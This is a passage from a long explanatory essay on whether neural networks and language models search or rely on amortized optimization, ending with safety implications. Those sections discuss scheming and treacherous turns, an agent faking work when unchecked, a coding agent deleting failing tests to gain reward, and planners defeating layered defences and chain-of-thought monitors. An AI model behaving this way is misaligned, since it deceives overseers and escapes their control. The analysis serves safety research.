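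There is convincing evidence that the network represents candidate routes and selects one. More than one route is active at once, the routes affect each other, and cutting the connections between two directions leaves both routes active. Nobody has shown this much for Leela's policy network. It is reasonable to call the process a search in the narrow sense, at least for the route of a single box.

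It is less clear that the scores measure value. The researchers' own slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call them "sort of a value function". Training penalized every step, so a planner that maximized reward would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal routes. The network usually takes the shorter one, but only because a short path tends to connect first.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a box that had a 7-square route and a 13-square route to its target. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each path already drawn. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one had higher values when it arrived, and the network chose it. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. Someone who assumed that the network was minimizing steps would have predicted the wrong path in the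 first case.

The network searches, but its objective is "explicitly represented" only if that phrase is read loosely. It represents the targets explicitly and grows paths from them, but its preference for short routes comes from the speed at which paths grow and isn't represented anywhere.

It is less clearly a search in the broad sense. The network handles new layouts, extra boxes and, with some help, larger boards, but its goal is always to get boxes onto targets. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier project that led to this research, calls a maze-solving network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited, a reservation that also applies to the Sokoban network.

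The interventions changed the network's route but not its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually found and followed a better one. Nobody has yet reported making the same mechanism work toward a different goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets.

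## Where language models fall

The Sokoban network can pursue only one kind of goal, but people can give a language model almost any goal they can describe. Language models are also harder to classify because optimization can happen in training, within a forward pass, or across the many passes that produce a written answer.

The training of language models is easy to classify because it is direct optimization over the weights, as it is for other networks. Pretraining optimizes the weights to predict each next token in a large body of text. After training, a forward pass outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

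### Why writing adds steps

Under the rule "halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one", 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1, and each step needs the result of the one before. A model might have memorized this well-known case, but for most large numbers it has to work through the steps. In one forward pass, information only moves up from each layer to the next, so the model runs out of layers before it finishes. If it writes down each number, the next pass can read that number at the bottom layer and continue from there.

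Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this. They break a network into operations with at most two inputs and count the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, this chain has at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

operations, where T is the length of the text. At the longest text the model accepts, that makes 11,662. Doubling the length of the prompt adds only 20 operations to the chain, but each token the model writes can add another 11,000 or so. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens could therefore involve more than 11 million operations in sequence. These are upper bounds, and much of the depth goes on routine work such as adding up long lists of numbers.

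The definition has to exclude enormous circuits, because a giant lookup table could compute any function with very little depth. Like a universal plan, such a table saves time by being larger.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth in models with public weights mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

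Chain of thought is thus computation at decision time, and a model can do more of it on a harder problem. That alone doesn't make it optimization, because a model could write a thousand tokens without evaluating anything against an objective.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model's forward pass comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. In one test, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit, rhyming "rabbit" with "grab it".

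Lindsey and colleagues studied a model writing rhyming couplets and found activation patterns for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model doesn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. Anthropic reports that when the researchers removed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line.

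The same edits changed the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break. This is look-ahead in the sense used for Leela, because the model's representation of a future word affects the words before it.

Attempts to repeat the result in open models have had mixed success, partly because "planning" can mean two things. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it picks the second line's words to lead up to that rhyme. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

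In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found only the first kind in the Qwen3 family. When they weakened the patterns for a couplet's rhyme and strengthened those for a different rhyme, the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not fit it any better. When the researchers gave the model those words without the intervention, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

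Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can detect a coming rhyme in activations that the model doesn't use to produce it. In three model families, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. But when they replaced the activations there, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on them. The other models kept using the rhyme word in the first line, which was still available to them. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also tried Anthropic's test on open models, and edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

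The open models are not Claude, so these failures don't refute the original finding. But they suggest that early planning of rhymes is less general than the one famous example might imply. Unlike a Sokoban player, who has to commit to a push, a language model can easily put off choosing a rhyme because attention lets it look back at "grab it" whenever it needs to.

There is evidence that Claude looks ahead and represents more than one candidate, which is about what researchers have shown for Leela. But even in Claude, there is no evidence of a step that scores "rabbit" against "habit" and rejects one.

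### Gradient descent on examples in the prompt

A stronger case for direct optimization inside a forward pass comes from in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output that goes with 3. A solver could fit y = wx by gradient descent on

½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3.

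A simplified attention head can get the same number without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input to get weights of 3 and 6, sums the earlier outputs using those weights (3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30), and multiplies the sum by 0.1 to get 3. Each further layer can repeat the step on the remaining errors, halving the distance to the right answer, 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) described this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They also trained small networks of simplified attention layers on random regression problems. The trained one-layer networks behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they also transformed the inputs in a way that sped up the descent. Von Oswald and colleagues called such networks mesa-optimizers.

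This is a fairly clear case of direct optimization within a forward pass. The procedure works for slopes that never appeared in training. If every output in the prompt is 50 times larger, the prediction is too.

Later researchers questioned how far the result extends. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, found that ordinary transformers trained on regression improve from layer to layer more like Newton's method, which converges much faster. In the example above, the predictions would be:

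| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

That changes the name of the algorithm but leaves the conclusion alone, since Newton's method is direct optimization as well.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised a more damaging objection in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The networks in the earlier work had hand-set weights or were trained only on regression. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a real language model, and found that the two behaved differently. For instance, they differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples, which has no effect on gradient descent when it uses all the examples at once.

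Training can put an optimizer inside a forward pass when the task calls for one and the steps fit into the layers. It is not yet known whether a general-purpose language model runs such an optimizer on an ordinary prompt. The model may well recognise a familiar task instead of fitting anything to the prompt.

### Models that loop before they write

Developers can also add serial steps without adding text, by running some of a model's layers several times before each token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that, on addition problems, a few layers looped to a total depth of 12 did nearly as well as 12 separate layers. More loops aren't always better. In one *RecurTrace* (2026) test, when every input got the same number of loops, accuracy peaked at two loops. The paper's model instead learns when to stop for each input.

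Looping has become commercially important. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that Astra uses it, though the statement about Astra's depth would allow only a modest amount of looping.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, claim that the looped model Huginn searches. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and loops a block of four layers. It was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its output stage can produce an answer after any loop. Cui and Ye gave it 260 multiple-choice questions, each in 25 answer orders, and recorded the probabilities of all four options after each of 30 loops.

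At first the options had roughly equal probabilities. Then one took the lead, often a wrong one that resembled the question. When asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases.

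In 72% of these switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar to the question. The new option was correct in 52% of them. By the reported figures, every abandoned answer was wrong, so switching to another option at random would have been correct a third of the time.

Cui and Ye also report that cases with backtracking were 34% more accurate than the rest, and conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. The comparison can't show this, because the two groups may contain different questions. A better test would prevent the model from switching answers and measure the change in accuracy. They did run one experiment on difficulty, in which the model's probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated.

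This may not count as search, because a system can meet their definition of backtracking without rejecting anything. As a made-up example, suppose option A's score is always 1, while option B's score after i loops is 1.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁱ), because the evidence for B takes longer to compute. B's score goes 0.3, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89, 1.01. A leads for four loops and B leads from then on, so this counts as backtracking, although neither score depends on the other and nothing evaluates A and discards it. The same problem came up with Leela, whose preferred move also changes from layer to layer.

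The options were also in the prompt, so the model didn't have to generate candidates. The results show that extra loops can correct a shallow first answer. To show that the model searches, researchers would need evidence like that from Sokoban, where they cut the connections between two competing directions and found that both stayed active.

### How much models can do without writing

The newest evaluations measure how hard a problem a model can solve when it has to answer immediately. A common metric is the no-CoT time horizon, roughly how long a human needs for tasks that the model can complete without a chain of thought in half of its attempts.

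Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a research model with an adjustable number of loops. The model's horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass through the looped layers to 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve with more loops. One would expect this pattern if loops add computation at decision time but facts must already be in the weights.

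Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* and found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity in the pretrained model and with some architecture changes. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

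The link to pretraining makes sense if we think of pretraining as amortization. Text often gives a result, such as the answer to a sum or the next move in a game, without the steps that led to it. To predict the result, a model has to do in one pass some of what the writer did in many steps. A model that predicts text better has probably compressed more of that work into its weights.

The evidence is mostly correlational. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more of it and argues that lower perplexity consistently goes with stronger abilities of this kind, but newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early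 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If the relationship holds, these abilities should now be growing faster.

Depth has grown slowly, so most of this improvement presumably comes from better use of the available layers. This is an improvement in amortized optimization, and it changes which problems a model can answer at once and which it has to work through.

### Does written reasoning compare candidates?

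In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A reasoning model asked to make 18 from 2, 5 and 8 might write 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 (too low), then 5 × 8 − 2 = 38 (too high), and then 2 × 5 + 8 = 18. This appears to be search in the narrow sense, with candidates, a test and a result. It also looks like search in the broad sense, since changing the target to 38 would change the answer.

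A reasoning model could also write phrases like "wait, let me check" because it learned from many examples that contain them, without any effect on its answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. After reaching a first answer, the models mostly confirmed it and seldom changed it. Much of the apparent checking therefore doesn't select between answers, at least on those problems. But the study concerns what happens after the first complete answer, and a model may discard many partial attempts before that.

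Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied where the habits come from. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two small models, Qwen and Llama, playing Countdown. Qwen improved far more than Llama, and it had checked and backtracked more before the training. Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples with these behaviours, even when the examples reached wrong answers.

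This suggests that a model can learn the form of a search separately from learning to reach correct answers. The form may still be useful, because the models that had it later improved much more than those without it.

Written search also has drawbacks. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Countdown and Sudoku, some on records of searches that included dead ends and others only on correct solutions. Given equal computation, the models trained only on solutions did better on Countdown by making many independent attempts, while the models trained to backtrack did better on Sudoku. A model that backtracks keeps extending one long attempt, and if it is following a poor strategy, starting over may work better.

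Longer reasoning gives uneven gains in larger models as well. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine models on tasks including mathematics, calendar planning and navigation. The benefit varied by task and shrank as problems became harder, and using more tokens did not reliably raise accuracy. On some tasks, a conventional model given several attempts and a perfect checker came close to the average performance of the best reasoning models of early 2025.

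A process can be both a learned routine and a search. MCTS is also a routine, and it counts as search because its next step depends on how its candidates scored. The same test applies to a language model. A researcher could change "too low" to "correct" partway through a Countdown solution and see whether the model stops. If it does, the written checks control the search. If it continues, the text may reflect computation that happens elsewhere, or may have little connection to any such computation.

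On current evidence, reasoning models sometimes compare and discard candidates in writing, and sometimes only write as though they were doing so. Counting how often the word "wait" appears doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Reinforcement learning as amortized sampling

Developers mostly train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common recipe as training on long written solutions followed by reinforcement learning. In a typical version of the second stage:

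1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem.
2. A program checks each final answer.
3. Training raises the probability of solutions that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the rest.

The first two steps search by sampling. The third trains the policy on the results, so that a single attempt is more likely to succeed later. Expert Iteration did much the same for Hex, using tree search instead of repeated sampling.

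If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 47% for p = 1/100 and 6% for p = 1/1,000. When every attempt fails, they all get the same score, so there is nothing to reinforce. The policy can only amortize solutions that sampling finds, although what it learns from one problem may help with another.

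A model may learn that a certain kind of problem calls for a certain trick. It has then stored the result of earlier search, as in ordinary amortization. But it may also learn to try things out and check them, in which case training has produced a policy that carries out direct optimization as it writes. The chain of thought in the Countdown example would be a case of this.

### New abilities or likelier ones?

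*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute about what this training achieves. The paper compared models' performance on mathematics, code and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

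For example, suppose two kinds of problem are equally common. The original model solves the first kind 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already had, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve. But they found that distillation from a stronger model could add new solutions. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki similarly describes training reasoning models as "unlocking" a capability of pretrained ones.

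The original model with 256 attempts and a checker is a direct optimizer, and the trained model with one attempt is the amortized policy that replaces this search. As in chess, the search still finds answers that the policy misses.

The narrowing is not inevitable. A standard version of the training objective rewards correct answers and penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. For a given problem, its ideal solution is

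π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model, r is 1 for a correct answer y and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). If that factor were 999, a problem solved once in 1,000 attempts would become one solved every other time. No problem that the original model could solve would become harder. When performance with many attempts does fall, the cause must lie in how real training departs from this ideal, for example because changes that help with one kind of problem spread to another through the shared weights. That is an amortization gap.

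One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the original models may reach some correct answers by lucky guesses. Answers in the American AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if a language model also judged its reasoning correct. The trained model then stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems, even with many attempts. But guessing can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, and code is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck.

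Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed however many times they sampled it. It improved most where the original had been weakest.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, which used invented operations on strings of text. The model first learned each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then let it handle longer combinations it had never practised. Since the operations were invented, the model can't have been recalling solutions from pretraining.

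The dispute is partly about what counts as an "ability". People who agree that training raises a model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 can still disagree about whether the model gained a new ability. For most users it did, because they have no checker to find the one good answer among a thousand. The dispute is also about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what feasible sampling would find. *ProRL* and the string experiment are fairly good evidence that it can, though short training on a narrow set of problems often doesn't.

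### A classification by level

| Level | Kind of optimization | Search in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Direct, with weights as the candidates | Yes, if gradient descent counts |
| One forward pass | Mostly amortized, with look-ahead in some models. Small networks trained on regression also optimize directly for a few steps | Not shown in general-purpose models |
| Loops before a token | The same learned layers refine an answer repeatedly | Suggested, but not shown |
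| Written reasoning | Direct when later steps depend on how earlier candidates did, and otherwise amortized | Sometimes |
| Many samples and a checker | Direct, with the model supplying candidates | Yes |

In the last row, a program outside the model makes the selection, so this isn't a property of the model. The table includes it because people often call the whole arrangement "the model", much as they did with the ChessBench player.

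The same model can appear in several rows. When it names the capital of France, it uses one pass per token and doesn't compare alternatives. Given a Countdown puzzle and room to write, it may try six combinations and keep the last. If the user forbids it to write, it is limited to what its layers can do in one pass, and its success will depend on how much of the work was already done during training.

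## What the distinction implies for safety

If training determines most of a system's behaviour, its developers may be able to predict what it will do by testing it and examining its training data. A system that works out its answers at decision time is more likely to surprise them. Millidge drew several conclusions about safety from this distinction, and other researchers have used it in arguments about deception and how to find a network's goals.

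### Staying close to past behaviour

In the Conjecture post, Millidge argues that a planner with enough compute can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it did before. A learned mapping depends on how its network generalizes, so Millidge expects its behaviour to stay near what it learned in training. If the training data make unsafe actions very unlikely, more compute should make the system safer, because it brings the mapping closer to the data. The main risk is then misgeneralization, where the network gives a dangerous action more probability than the data support.

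The same rule can have different consequences in a new environment. Barnett's hypothetical lunar lander steers towards red ground, as it did in training, and is destroyed when the red ground is a crater. Developers might predict every action of such a system and still not foresee the harm.

A low probability of harm also offers less protection once something searches over the mapping's outputs. Suppose a language model writes a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 responses then contains at least one harmful response with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the system returns the highest-scoring response, and harmful responses happen to score highest, users will get a harmful response about 63% of the time instead of 0.1%. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, is a simple case of building a direct optimizer on top of an amortized one, which one commenter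 on Millidge's post expected developers to do.

### The dataset and the reward

Millidge thinks that developers can control only the reward function of a direct optimizer with unlimited power. For an amortized system, the dataset matters as well. The CoinRun experiments support this, since moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour without any change to the reward.

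This seems to let developers make a system safe by keeping harmful behaviour out of its data, but a system trained on capable behaviour can also learn the harmful parts of it. Another commenter pointed out that a reinforcement learning agent with more compute gathers more experience, so its dataset can also include the unwanted solutions a planner would find. Removing them could be as hard as stopping a planner from choosing them.

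Suppose developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests, and in one attempt the agent deletes the tests that fail. If the reward doesn't detect this, training will strengthen the behaviour, and the finished policy may delete tests without any search. Filtering the text that developers collected beforehand wouldn't help, because the agent produced the bad example itself.

### Smooth improvement

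Millidge also expects amortized systems to improve predictably, with sharply diminishing returns. For instance, if a model's loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Sudden jumps in capability from very little new data would then be unlikely.

A smooth fall in loss can produce a rapid rise in what a system can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

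The pace can also change, as it did in early 2026, when OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall much faster. A commenter added that researchers can't measure every kind of unfamiliar data, so a trend on familiar data may not show how fast misgeneralization will decline. Millidge's claim is plausible for the loss, but the loss is only a rough guide to harmful behaviour, which is what developers need to predict.

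### The textbook from 2100

Millidge also argued that better prediction of existing text would bring a model no closer to writing the textbook from 2100, because the existing text doesn't contain the answer. Recent results in mathematics test this argument.

In 2026, AI models solved hundreds of mathematical problems whose solutions did not appear in any text. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the largest release, which covered 372 problems. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT.

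Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

The results that contradict expert opinion are even harder to explain as imitation. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and researchers had been trying since the 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. A model that only reproduced what researchers believed would probably have answered 2.

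The finished proofs were not in the models' training text, although the models did to some extent recombine ideas they had read. For example, one of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that this paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A textbook from 2100 would presumably build on existing ideas too.

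### How the models worked

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute for each of its model's results at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model made progress on roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more compute.

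There is much less information about the reasoning. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. In August it had also published "reasoning walkthroughs" for ten results, but Willison (2026) notes that the model reconstructed these from reasoning traces that remain unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't count how often the model proposed an idea, tested it and gave it up.

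People have sometimes done part of the selecting. In an earlier set of attempts at research problems, OpenAI staff suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. But elaborate guidance may not be necessary. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said a public Claude model reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

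Current reasoning models also learn from more than text. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o3. An OpenAI researcher quoted in The Decoder attributed the company's 2025 mathematics olympiad model to advances in reinforcement learning and in scaling compute at test time. The model behind the October results probably had similar training.

So the results show that a system built on text prediction can supply a solution missing from its training text. They don't refute Millidge's claim about prediction alone, because these models also learned from rewards and computed for hours on each problem. Millidge already regarded chain of thought as a basic kind of direct optimization, but the textbook argument left out how much this could add.

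### Why checking matters

Computing at decision time can find a text that prediction would almost never produce. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model proposes the right next step one time in ten. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 10^(−20), so generating complete proofs until one works is hopeless. If the model can tell right steps from wrong ones as it goes, it needs about ten proposals for each step, or about 200 in all.

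This depends heavily on the quality of the check. If the model also accepts 5% of wrong steps, then out of 100 proposals it accepts 10 right steps and 4.5 wrong ones. Only 69% of the accepted steps are right, and the chance that all 20 are right is about 1 in 1,700.

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. In the eWeek article, the AI researcher Gary Marcus makes the general point that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, unlike most real-world decisions.

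A textbook on making AI safe would contain some mathematics and repeatable experiments, but also advice about systems that nobody has built yet. A model trained on people's approval of such advice might learn to write advice that people find convincing, whether or not it is correct. Millidge's pessimism about the textbook may therefore still be justified in practice, though the obstacle would be the lack of a reliable way to check the advice, not the absence of the answer from the training data.

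### Does scheming need search?

A scheming AI would pretend to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In a treacherous turn, it would cooperate until it had a good chance of succeeding without their consent, then stop.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that a system that plans explicitly, possibly by searching, is more likely to reason its way to a treacherous turn. A powerful controller that never compares options could still be severely misaligned, but it wouldn't plan a betrayal. Demski adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

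One reason to agree is that a real opportunity to escape human control probably never occurs in training, so training can't directly reinforce a response to it. The system would have to work out for itself that it should wait and what it should wait for.

Simpler forms of deception don't require this. Suppose that developers check only some of an agent's work and reward anything that looks finished when they don't check. Training could produce a rule to do the work properly when there are signs of a check and fake it otherwise. An agent following this rule deceives the developers without any search. They could expose it with a type of check it hasn't seen before. A planner would be harder to catch, because it could work out what the new check would detect.

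Planning also undermines safety measures that depend on several layers of defence. The commenter who compared three prisoners imagined a prison with five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the probability that all five fail together is 0.1^5, so the prison has a 99.999% chance of holding someone who never plans an escape. A prisoner who plans for even an hour a day will look for a situation in which all five fail at once, so the calculation no longer applies. The calculation could also be wrong for a system that never plans, if the layers share a weakness, for example because five monitors learned from the same data.

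Search isn't enough for scheming, though. The cart's online controller works out the best motor input at every step, but it can only choose a number between −1 and 1. A schemer needs options that include deceiving people, and it needs some model of how they will respond.

If a deception takes many steps to plan, a language model may have to write them down, where a monitor could read them. This protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing, even if no one ever finds a search inside a forward pass.

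### Defining the danger by behaviour

Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* defines the danger, "malign generalization", without mentioning search. It happens when developers train a system for one objective and, after deployment, the system does something so bad that they would have preferred it to fail completely. An agent that competently collects useless keys is a harmless version of this.

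Mikulik, who helped define mesa-optimizers in 2019, agreed that talking about mesa-optimization is too specific for the practical worry. But Mikulik thought that talking only about malign generalization was too limiting, because solutions will probably depend on a detailed account of how agents are structured. Mikulik wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the reward it was trained on, whether or not the system is an optimizer.

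Another commenter worried that readers of the 2019 paper imagine a system with an explicit search, world model and utility function. They wanted researchers to test their proposals against any system that behaves as if it has the wrong goal. This standard is sensible because a method that extracts an objective from an internal search would not help with Barnett's lander, which has no such objective. Varying the colour of the landing pads in training would help whether or not the lander searches.

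### Finding the search and reading its objective

Still, an internal search could make a network easier to control. Kees and janus, in *Searching for Search*, describe a possible way to do this:

1. Find the part of the network that searches.
2. Find the part that gives the search its target.
3. Read the target and, if it is wrong, replace it.

One argument is that a general-purpose search needs a separate target because the same procedure has to work for many problems. A network trained for a single goal might also have a separate target if it breaks its problem into smaller ones and searches for a solution to each.

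A transformer's design could make this harder. Suppose a network has three layers, and each moves the current answer halfway towards x², starting from 0. At x = 2, the target is 4 and the answers are 2, 3 and 3.5. An engineer now wants to change the target to 0. If all three layers read the target from one place, a single edit there makes the final answer 0. But each layer has its own weights and may calculate the target separately. If the engineer edits only the last layer, the final answer is 1.5, which isn't close to either target.

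Kees and janus also warn that the tools for finding a target can mislead. A probe that seems to detect king safety in a chess network might be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Changing what a network represents is also difficult. For example, it is hard to make a network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without damaging the rest of its arithmetic.

Hudson is more pessimistic in *Searching for Searching for Search*, arguing that the project may not be worth pursuing. A narrow definition of search could miss the kind that a network uses, while one broad enough to cover every kind gives researchers little idea what to look for. A forward pass also has a limited number of steps, so a network would have to approximate many searches with a series of heuristics. Hudson's most serious objection is that many types of search have no consistent objective, so researchers might find the search and still not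 learn the network's goal.

The Sokoban network provides evidence for both views. Once researchers found its search, they could steer the boxes and explain why the network failed on large boards, so the work was worth doing. But they found no function that scores a finished plan, which fits Hudson's objection. The network was also small, so the same work would be much harder on a language model.

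### If there is no separate objective

Hudson suggests looking for parts of a search instead. Researchers could try to identify the options a network is considering, or individual operations such as evaluating or modifying an option. These are easier to define than search as a whole, and tracking them through training could reveal when a network begins to combine them. Finding deceiving people or seizing power among the options would be a warning sign even if nobody knew the network's ultimate goal.

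Some of this already works in small networks. Researchers can read likely later moves from Leela's activations, although they haven't found an objective there. They also made Leela less sensitive to threats, which recovered most of the solutions it had forgotten. They could therefore measure and adjust a harmful tendency without identifying a goal.

Hudson also thinks that a conclusive finding of no search would be reassuring, because it would imply that the model has a limited ability to generalize, making deception less likely. Such a finding would be some evidence against carefully planned deception in new situations, but the model could still follow a rule like the agent's "fake it unless there are signs of a check". Search could also still happen in the model's written reasoning or in a program built around the model.

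Researchers can also learn what a system responds to by changing its circumstances. In the experiments with invented documents, researchers found that a late version of OpenAI's o3 was strongly sensitive to what a grader rewarded, and they measured this without having to find a search or an objective inside the model.
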